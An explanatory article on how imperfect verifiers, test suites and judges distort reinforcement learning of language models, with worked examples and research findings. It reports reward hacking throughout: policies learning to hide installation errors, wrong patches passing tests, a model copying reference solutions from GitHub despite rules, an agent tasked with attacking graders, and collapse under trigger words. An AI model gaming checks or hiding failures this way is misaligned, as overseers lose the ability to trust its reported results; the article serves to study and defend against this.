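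Their examples use an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4 because nobody knows to repair it. Not trying is worth 0. On average, an attempt with normal logging is then worth 1, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 0.

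The evaluator sees a message when the installation succeeds, but can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt, since both leave the log empty. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 25% likely, it values an empty log at −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, more than the honest attempt, so the policy learns to hide them. Hiding errors loses this advantage only if the evaluator's estimate rises above 50%.

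But a suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification. Suppose another package always installs successfully, is worth 4 and writes nothing to the log. The agent can add a long log as proof, which reduces the value by 1 because someone has to read it. If the evaluator thinks there is less than a 75% chance that silence means success, the long log looks better and the policy learns to write it. A more trusting evaluator gives a silent installation and no installation equal credit. The software team would have the same difficulty with reviewers who see only the finished patch and the test log.

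### Detection falls as the generator gets stronger

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, verifying without an answer key, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the gap didn't arise simply because the stronger model failed on harder problems.

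Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions with fewer obvious flaws. In a judge model's review of 98,782 wrong solutions, self-contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing answers were less common when the generator was stronger. When a strong model makes an early mistake, it tends to reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute. If a problem's key is wrong, every generator appears to fail on it, so the problem stays in the comparison, and a strong generator's "wrong" answer is more likely to be right than a weak one's.

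The drop in detection limits how much a self-improvement loop gains from filtering. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers in both cases. If it catches 68% of a weak generator's errors, filtering raises the share of right answers from 40% to 66%. For a strong generator that starts at 80%, catching 17% of errors raises the share to only 82%. A better verifier may not restore the gain, since GPT-4o added little over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on solutions by strong generators. Two verifiers trained to reason at length also caught fewer errors as the generators improved.

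These were different generators, not successive versions of one policy. Gupta and Joshi come closer to measuring what happens during training, in a study where a weak judge scored medical answers against a rubric. Among the criteria for which the policy newly gained credit, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. The growth under the weak judge could come from subtler mistakes or from the policy learning to exploit the judge, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

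### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

Outcome scoring scores only the final result, while process scoring scores the steps that led to it. An answer checker scores outcomes, so it can't detect a faulty step in a solution that ends in the right answer. Suppose 60% of a policy's solutions use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, and the other 40% use faulty reasoning and are right 30% of the time. Then about 18% of the accepted solutions contain faulty reasoning, and GRPO gives them the same advantage as the sound ones in their group.

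Gupta and Joshi cite a case from inductive logic, where the task is to find a general rule that explains labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained with verifiable rewards sometimes listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, so their answers were useless for new examples. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

Outcome scoring also discards information about failures. A solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth gets the same zero as nonsense. Process scoring can distinguish the two, but it requires judging every step, usually with a reward model trained to score steps, called a process reward model.

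### Harms that appear after scoring

Some failures have no visible effect until someone uses the output. For example, in one kind of error that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted, an instruction to delete inactive user accounts lost its condition. The text still reads smoothly, but running the command would delete every account.

In a loop, the delay lets the failure spread. Suppose 5% of the coding model's fixes open a security hole, and attackers first exploit one after three months. The team trains a new version every week on accepted fixes. Suppose also that the tests accept 90% of the insecure fixes, because they are simpler, and 80% of the others. The odds of an insecure fix then grow by a factor of 1.125 each week. After 13 weeks, about 20% of fixes are insecure, and the first report concerns a fix by a model the team replaced long ago.

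### When the scores come out equal

An evaluator may notice a failure and still give the learner nothing to work with. GRPO learns only from groups with unequal scores. If a fraction $f$ of outputs contains a failure, and the score depends on nothing else, a group of $G$ outputs has unequal scores with probability

$$1 - f^G - (1-f)^G.$$

With eight outputs per group, the chance that a group contains outputs both with and without a given failure is 99% if the failure occurs in half of all outputs, but only 0.8% if it occurs in one output per thousand or in 999 per thousand. A failure that occurs in nearly every output is therefore as hard to learn from as one that almost never occurs, even if the evaluator catches it every time. Gupta and Joshi note that uniform groups are common even with a correct verifier. Some training methods discard these groups, which saves computation but doesn't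 recover the missing signal.

Pass/fail scores also don't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. A fix that gets the date format wrong and a fix that wipes the customer database both score 0, so training doesn't favor the first over the second.

The score can even favor wrong outputs. If a group's pass rate is $p$ and one kind of output passes with probability $a$, that kind of output has an average advantage of roughly $(a-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the verifier accepts a polished mistake 90% of the time and the policy's average output 80% of the time, the mistake has an average advantage of 0.25. Training therefore makes the mistake more common, even though the verifier rejects it 10% of the time.

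### Letting evaluators see more

Step-level checks address both the faulty reasoning and the equal scores, but they work poorly as the main reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. In another study, 43% of the gain in a process reward model's scores disappeared when the policy's responses were rephrased, which means much of the reward had gone to wording. A third approach used the process reward model only when every output in a group had failed, and avoided the exploitation seen when that model supplied the reward. The model then breaks ties in groups from which the policy would otherwise learn nothing, while the outcome check still determines what counts as success. For the logic tasks, a stricter outcome check that used equivalent versions of each problem was enough to keep the proxy close to the true reward.

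AI critics, which point out faults for an evaluator or for the model itself, could help people who lack time, but the evidence so far is limited. In Chen and colleagues' study of literary translation with nine language models, rounds of criticism and revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. A critic like that could make mistakes harder to spot. Critics that solve the problem themselves also introduce their own errors. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of its wrong rejections on hard problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) makes a more favourable claim in its title, for models trained on AI feedback. An opponent in a debate can point out a flaw the judge would have overlooked, but only if the opponent can find it.

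A team should test a critic on the policy's own mistakes, because planted ones can be much easier to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) requires this because a verifier can do well on random errors and still miss those its generator tends to make. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checking, three language models detected 92% to 100% of fake references designed to fool them but only 66% to 73% of those a language model had generated. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A detector of this kind had scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, on a scale where 50% is chance, but theirs did little better than chance on the models that preference training had made misleading.

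For missing evidence, Lang and colleagues tried correcting the reward model for what the evaluator could see. This produced the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary preference training had not, and they put one of the three down to luck. The correction requires knowing exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation. Even then, if two outcomes look identical, the evaluator's choices reveal only their average value. Showing the evaluator the missing log is simpler where it is possible, and Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones. (Extra scrutiny can also teach a policy to conceal what it would lose reward for, which is a question of incentives.)

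Delayed outcomes can reveal faults that no reviewer would have looked for, provided the team doesn't let a judge overrule them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when a revision fixed a problem only because someone complained, an AI judge often failed to prefer it. In the bug-fixing loop, it is safer to turn a late report into a new test, which then catches the same fault in every later round.

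## Which intended behaviours are never tested?

Tests written after complaints cover only faults that someone has already run into. To look for others, the software team can write a specification listing each thing a function should do, then ask which test, if any, would fail if the function didn't do it.

### One function and its tests

Suppose the coding model has repaired this function, which deletes inactive accounts:

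```python
def delete_inactive(accounts, limit):
    deleted = 0
    for account in list(accounts):
        if account.idle_days > limit and not account.is_admin:
            accounts.remove(account)
            deleted += 1
    return deleted
```

The function removes every account that has been idle for more days than the limit, unless the account belongs to an administrator, and returns the number removed. The suite has three tests, all with a limit of 90 days. Test A uses one account, idle for 100 days, and checks that the function removes it. Test B uses one account, idle for 10 days, and checks that the function keeps it. Test C uses accounts idle for 10, 100 and 200 days and checks that the function returns 2.

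| Requirement | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete accounts idle for longer than the limit | ✓ | | |
| Keep accounts idle for the limit or less | | ✓ | |
| Keep administrators' accounts | | | |
| Return the number deleted | | | ✓ |

The third row is empty, so a fix that deleted every idle administrator would pass.

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't reveal this problem. Test A alone runs every line of the function, including the administrator check, but its account isn't an administrator's, so the result would be the same without the check. A test that called the function and ignored the result would also reach 100% line coverage. To test a requirement, the team needs an input for which breaking the requirement changes the result, and it has to compare that result with the right one.

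### Seeded faults

Mutation testing measures the gap by putting small faults into working code and counting how many of them the tests catch. Here are three such faults for this function.

| Seeded fault | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change `>` to `<` | Deletes active accounts and keeps idle ones | All three tests fail |
| Change `>` to `>=` | Also deletes accounts idle for exactly 90 days | All three tests pass |
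| Remove `and not account.is_admin` | Also deletes idle administrators | All three tests pass |

The suite runs 100% of the lines but catches only one of the three faults. The second fault survives because test B tries only an account idle for far less than the limit, even though "Keep accounts idle for the limit or less" has a tick in the table of requirements. Two more tests, one with an idle administrator and one with an account idle for exactly 90 days, would catch both surviving faults.

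Mutation testing can't replace the list of requirements, because it only changes code that exists. If the original function had no administrator check, no seeded fault could remove it. Some changes, such as swapping the two conditions in the `if` line, also have no effect on behaviour, so a suite can miss them without having a gap.

The same method works on programs that grade results instead of code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. The tasks' own graders then scored the 780 corrupted outputs. Thirty-five graders accepted no outputs with clear errors larger than their stated precision, but four did. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when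 the locations of the optimum were missing. An AI agent that Rajan had instructed to attack the graders finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on all of them, so the attack alone would have made those four graders look sound.

### Tests that demand too much

Write $B(T)$ for the behaviour that the tests check, $B(P)$ for the behaviour that the task description requires, and $B(G)$ for everything the reference solution does. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, assume that in a well-formed task

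$$B(T) \subseteq B(P) \subseteq B(G).$$

The untested requirements are those in $B(P)$ but not in $B(T)$. In real benchmarks, $B(T)$ is often not a subset of $B(P)$, because the tests also require things that the description never mentions. The same suite can include extra requirements and miss intended ones, and an audit's findings depend on whether it starts from failed or successful attempts.

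OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Each problem was reviewed by at least six engineers, who found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of how the code was written, and in 18.8% they checked features that the description left out. One test suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so valid fixes that didn't use that name crashed. Another suite came from a code change that fixed three bugs, though the description covered only one.

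The 59.4% amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. It is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the audit examined only a sample of problems that a model often failed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass. The figure was 4.1% in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher, the largest difference between the two reviews. Reviewers can find a test that rejects good fixes by investigating failed attempts, but a missing test produces no failure, so they have to think of the untested behaviour themselves.

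In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its environment. Another 141 tested requirements that the instructions never stated, and 34 had insufficient tests. In one of those 34, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that stored nothing would pass. The engineers removed 33 of the 34 tasks and wrote new tests for none of them.

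To check each rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution wrote code from it. The instruction went into the new version only if that code passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the tests accept a correct solution, but it can't show that they reject wrong ones. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass the tests with wrong solutions on 100 of the new version's tasks, and it succeeded on 23. One of those solutions was supposed to rewrite queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

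Training data has the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two AI models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, then wrote patches that followed the description but differed from the reference solution in the suspicious detail. After this check, at least one model still judged that the tests reject correct work for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, and both did for 963. Attempts to repair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description without giving away the solution succeeded in only 184 of 588 cases.

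### Wrong fixes that pass

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that code benchmarks test too little. That year, the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%.

Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and it succeeded on 22.4% of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of 28.5%, from an early version of this work, for tasks that accept a patch known to be wrong. Rajan has since lowered that figure, after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as exploitable had accepted only the correct fix. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the same 49 tasks, averaged over three runs, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests.

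The rates also depend on what counts as wrong. Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference solution on any input tried, although a valid fix could also behave differently. If only differences on inputs described in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Both attackers had also seen some of the tests and part of the reference solution, which a policy in training normally would not see.

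Yao and colleagues instead examined 4,487 ordinary attempts that had passed their benchmarks' tests. An AI model split each task description into separate requirements, recorded which ones the existing tests covered, and wrote new tests for requirements that the attempt seemed to violate. A new test counted against an attempt only if the reference solution passed it and a second model agreed that the description required the behaviour it tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the attempts were wrong. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, although DeepSWE's developers had written their tests by hand to avoid weak ones. In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked that one set of compressed data was shorter than another but never decompressed the data. One attempt passed by cutting off the end of the data, which made it unreadable.

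Rajan also examined DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that passed, or 0.9%. This is lower than Yao and colleagues' rate, although the two audits started from similar observations. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models both classified 47 of these as wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12 of the 47, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. The two audits used different attempts and different models, but most of the gap seems to come from deciding which differences break a requirement, which models did in both audits. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound, and Yao and colleagues' rate could be too high if their reviewing model read the descriptions too strictly. Until people check a sample, DeepSWE's true rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

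A team can't find most of these gaps by reading the specification alone. Yao and colleagues also tried writing extra tests before looking at any attempts, and those tests caught only 13.4% of the patches that their full audit rejected on three benchmarks. The share rose to 72.4% when they audited a few attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. These tests were less precise than the full audit, which had accepted about half of the patches they rejected. The results give the software team a reason to return to the table of requirements after reading some of the policy's fixes.

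New tests also need checking. In Rajan's repair experiment, most of the tests a language model wrote were defective. An AI judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The team can run each new test to check that it passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong fix that prompted it.

### Does it matter for training?

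Wrong fixes do get into training data. Rajan examined the attempts used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept all of these attempts because the patches passed the tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed these and judged about a third of them wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. One of the wrong patches removed security checks from a login service.

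*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) suggests that such errors may do little harm to the model. The experiment, whose main questions and analysis were preregistered, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. One group of runs took its rewards from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from EvalPlus's additional tests, about 105 per exercise. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

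The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those with the additional tests. Zhang then used the additional tests to score both sets of runs on exercises kept out of training. There, the runs with the original tests finished 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss of up to 1.5 points as negligible. Two other small models also stayed within that margin.

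About half of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones were wrong. The others failed for different reasons, such as additional tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The wrong programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The 55 programs with the most persistent error were all different. The policy was therefore being rewarded for kinds of mistake it made before training, and showed no sign of learning to exploit the tests.

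This is reassuring for short runs of small models on short exercises. It is weaker evidence about long tasks or stronger policies, which may find errors they can reproduce on purpose. Such errors affect training differently. The additional tests also limited what Zhang could observe. If training damaged a behaviour that none of the 105 tests checks, the two groups would still look alike.

The experiment also gives the software team a low-effort way to decide, before training, which exercises need more tests. Zhang sampled 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and recorded what share of the passing answers failed the additional tests. This share was a good predictor of which exercises would later give undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Among the exercises it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% among the others.

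### Proofs of the wrong statement

A stricter checker doesn't make up for a requirement missing from the specification. Suppose the team uses a proof checker to prove that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list would also pass, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Checking whether a formal statement means what its author intended usually requires judgement. Of the 4,833 findings in the audit of formal mathematics benchmarks that Gupta and Joshi cite, 398 had a mechanical proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses a language model for errors of meaning. Its published prompts each cover one category of error and include an instruction to ask for review when the model isn't confident. A proof-based reward can therefore still depend on an AI judge to check the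 statements.

Another way to test a formalisation is to try to prove a stronger result than seems reachable. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a formal proof in geometry that at first assumed results from the published literature. The researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought reachable, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. Either would have pointed to a mistake in the formalisation or its sources. The agent didn't prove the stronger result, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then formally proved sources one by one. They point out that such a proof shows only that a source is true as formalised, so they also checked the main statements by hand.

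### Rubrics that leave things out

For essays or medical advice, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the study in which a weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit for medical answers, also describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a strong judge, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 92% of criteria. Using a strong judge removes much of the judge's own error but leaves the gaps in the rubric.

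The panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

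The weights help explain this. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about correctness or what to leave out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the share of the other criteria they met fell by 2.0. Multiplied by the weights, these changes are a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 0.2, so a policy could make many more errors and still raise its score by adding a little content. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might add. The physician-written rubrics in the HealthBench benchmark have a less severe imbalance, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and what to leave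 out.

The evidence that the weights caused the decline is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. All the judges were models, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. But the trained model's answers were longer, so length bias can't explain why the judges preferred the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults, which would test the explanation directly.

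### Rules of conduct

Some of the software team's requirements may concern how the model works rather than what it delivers. For example, the team may require the model to change only the files that the bug concerns, not to copy the fix from elsewhere, and to report a bug it can't fix instead of hiding it. Developers of general-purpose models collect such rules in documents called model specifications. The table of requirements can include these rules, with one rule per row and one evaluation per column. Tests that only run the finished program leave the rows for these three requirements empty, because the results don't depend on how the model arrived at its code.

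Dan and colleagues found a clear example on SWE-Bench Pro. In an earlier round of repairs, a frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. The hidden tests had scored all 351 as successes, so a third of them depended on access that the tests could not register. In a later check with the network open, 32 of 642 attempts by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the repository that the task came from. Dan and colleagues learned this from records of the attempts, since a pass rate contains no information about it. (They responded by cutting off the network, which enforces the rule but no longer tests whether a model would follow it.)

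Testing whether a model follows a rule requires tasks in which breaking the rule would help. If a bug is easy to fix from the files provided, a model has no reason to look elsewhere, so its good behaviour is weak evidence. Suppose the team runs 1,000 tasks and sees no breach, but the rule matters in only 20 of them. The true breach rate in such situations could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. For the rule about reporting failure, the team would have to include bugs that can't be fixed with the information available and count how often the model reports that it failed. It should also report these counts separately from the pass rate, because otherwise a model that breaks the rule to pass more tests would look like an improvement.

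## How much error in the signal can training tolerate?

In Zhang's experiment, leaky test suites raised the reward by more than 8 points without noticeably harming the model. One majority-vote run collapsed even though about 80% of its rewards were right at the start. A single limit on the error rate can't explain both results, because the effect of an error depends on whether it is random and, if it isn't, on whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

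### Random errors shrink the signal

With random errors, a right output earns an expected reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, whatever else they contain. In one formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*.$$

Youden's index $J$ is therefore the difference between the expected rewards of right and wrong outputs.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward. If a share $s$ of the outputs is right, this mean is $\rho^+ + Js$ on average. Subtracting it leaves, on average, $J(1-s)$ for a right output and $-Js$ for a wrong one, compared with $1-s$ and $-s$ under a perfect verifier. The constant $\rho^+$ cancels, so random errors weaken the expected signal by a factor of $J$ but don't change its direction. A test suite that passes 10% of wrong outputs and fails 10% of right ones keeps 80% of the signal.

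GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. The pass rate is $q = \rho^+ + Js$, so in a large group the average advantages of right and wrong outputs differ by $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. If 20% of the fixes are right, this difference is 1.82 with the same test suite and 2.5 with a perfect one, so 73% of the signal remains, compared with 80% without the division.

### When learning reverses

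Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for training over time. Let $b$ be the share of wrong outputs for one prompt, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the simplest version, with small updates and no chance differences between groups,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2.$$

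Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong outputs become more or less common. When $J$ is positive, they die out. When it is zero, the policy drifts only by chance. When it is negative, the verifier accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones, so wrong outputs take over.

Rad and colleagues conclude that errors with a positive $J$ change the speed of learning but not its end point, and that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps needed. But their analysis of late training shows a larger slowdown. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, but with any random false negatives it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Cutting the remaining errors by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With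 a perfect verifier, the standard deviation shrinks as failures become rare, so GRPO magnifies the few that remain. False negatives keep the standard deviation large, which limits this magnification.

The theory was tested on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B. The test suite's verdicts were treated as correct, and some of them were flipped at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

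| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to test the claim about end points, and the noisier runs were still behind after equal training. The fall at $J = -0.1$ is much steeper than the equation implies for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, pushing $J$ down further.

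The two settings with $J = 0.3$ show that false positives harm training more than false negatives here. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their theory of convergence rates, but the theory predicts the opposite, that late training converges faster without false negatives. The standard deviation of the rewards early in training explains the result better. Suppose 13% of the answers to a problem are right. Rejecting 70% of the right answers leaves a pass rate near 4% and a standard deviation of 0.19, whereas accepting 70% of the wrong answers gives a pass rate of 74% and a standard deviation of 0.44. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives a stronger signal. In groups of eight, the size they used, the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. On problems that the model usually solves, the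 difference would be larger with only false positives.

### A penalty for drifting changes the end point

These runs had no penalty for leaving the reference policy. With a penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the start. If $b_0$ is the reference policy's share of wrong outputs and $k$ the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, the resting point $b^*$ satisfies

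$$\log\frac{b^*}{1-b^*} = \log\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} - k\,J\,\frac{b^*(1-b^*)}{\sigma(b^*)}.$$

With $k = 10$, a policy that starts with 20% correct outputs reaches 87% under a perfect verifier. It reaches only 69% under a verifier that errs 25% of the time in each direction ($J = 0.5$), and further training doesn't close the gap. When $J$ is negative, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing completely, but the policy still ends up worse than it started. Random errors therefore lower the final accuracy in any loop that uses this penalty, which was part of GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it.

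### Three rounds with an exploitable error

Some systematic errors are out of the policy's control. A wrong answer key for one problem can give the policy undeserved rewards on that problem, but not on others. Exploitable errors are ones the policy can learn to trigger across problems, and a single average error rate can hide them.

Suppose 20% of the coding model's fixes are right, and the test suite accepts 90% of them. Another 75% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the suite accepts 5% of those. The remaining 5% hide the bug by catching every exception, and the suite always accepts them. The team trains on the accepted fixes, and the next model produces fixes in the same proportions as the accepted ones. The last column shows what would happen if the suite instead accepted wrong fixes at random, at their average rate of 10.9%.

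| After round | Right | Ordinary wrong | Always accepted | $J$ measured on these fixes | Right, with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.79 | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 14% | 19% | 0.31 | 67% |
| 2 | 76% | 1% | 23% | −0.07 | 94% |
| 3 | 74% | 0% | 26% | −0.10 | 99% |

After one round, the team can't tell random errors from the exploitable error by the share of correct fixes. From the third round on, the exploitable error makes the policy worse, and after 14 rounds fewer than half of its fixes are correct. Random errors nearly disappear, in line with the earlier odds calculation.

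The decline begins because the suite rejects a tenth of the correct fixes but accepts every fix that hides the bug. If it accepted every correct fix too, the share would level off at 80% instead of slowly collapsing. The false negatives would be harmless if the suite didn't also accept the fixes that hide the bug.

The sign rule still works here if the team measures $J$ again on the current fixes, because the value of 0.79 was measured before training and the mixture of outputs has since changed. GRPO would go wrong sooner than filtering because, even on the initial mixture, a fix that hides the bug has a higher average advantage (1.65) than a correct fix (1.43).

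### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors in actual training, using problems that add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scoring 256 outputs per step and using each problem only once. In each run they added one error rule to an exact verifier. They tested the trained models on 500 new problems, with 16 answers to each.

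| Verifier used in training | Qwen, right answers | OLMo, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
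| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, meaning the oracle reward lagged behind the exact verifier's run but reached a similar level. With the layout rule, the policy first stopped using the rejected layout and then learned normally. OLMo with 50% random false negatives may not fit this pattern, because it was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

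Training can work even when the verifier has a very high false negative rate. In another experiment, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. This was possible because the policy could change the property that caused the rejection. If a verifier rejects every answer on one subject, the policy can't get around the rejection and learns nothing about that subject.

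In a plateau, the oracle reward rises and then stalls. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every output passed by about step 50. The rewards in each group were then equal, so learning stopped while many answers were still slightly wrong. The stalled runs also gained less than the table suggests. The untrained Qwen model reaches 53.3% when it samples less randomly, and the stalled runs improved on that by between 11 and 16 points.

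In a collapse, the oracle reward falls. When the model was rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly", it opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was rewarded for "python", it instead wrote Python-like code, which it could not run, and followed it with an invented result. Rewarding "python" changed the model's whole way of answering to one that was useless for getting sums right.

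The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while the "python" rule caused complete collapse despite a very low initial false positive rate. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. This removed errors but made training worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

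The pattern held over three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. But it depended on what the model was likely to write. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same rule didn't harm it. A rule that accepted any answer of a certain length was usually hard to exploit and caused only delay.

Making the trigger unreliable also helped. When the verifier accepted wrong outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was close to normal. A positive $J$ helps explain this. Even if every output contains the trigger, a right answer passes 100% of the time and a wrong one 80%, so $J$ is 0.2 and the policy can still learn.

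### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues compare outputs that contain the trigger with the others. Let $S_t$ be the sampled outputs that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that output $y$ would get from the exact verifier. The conditional advantage is

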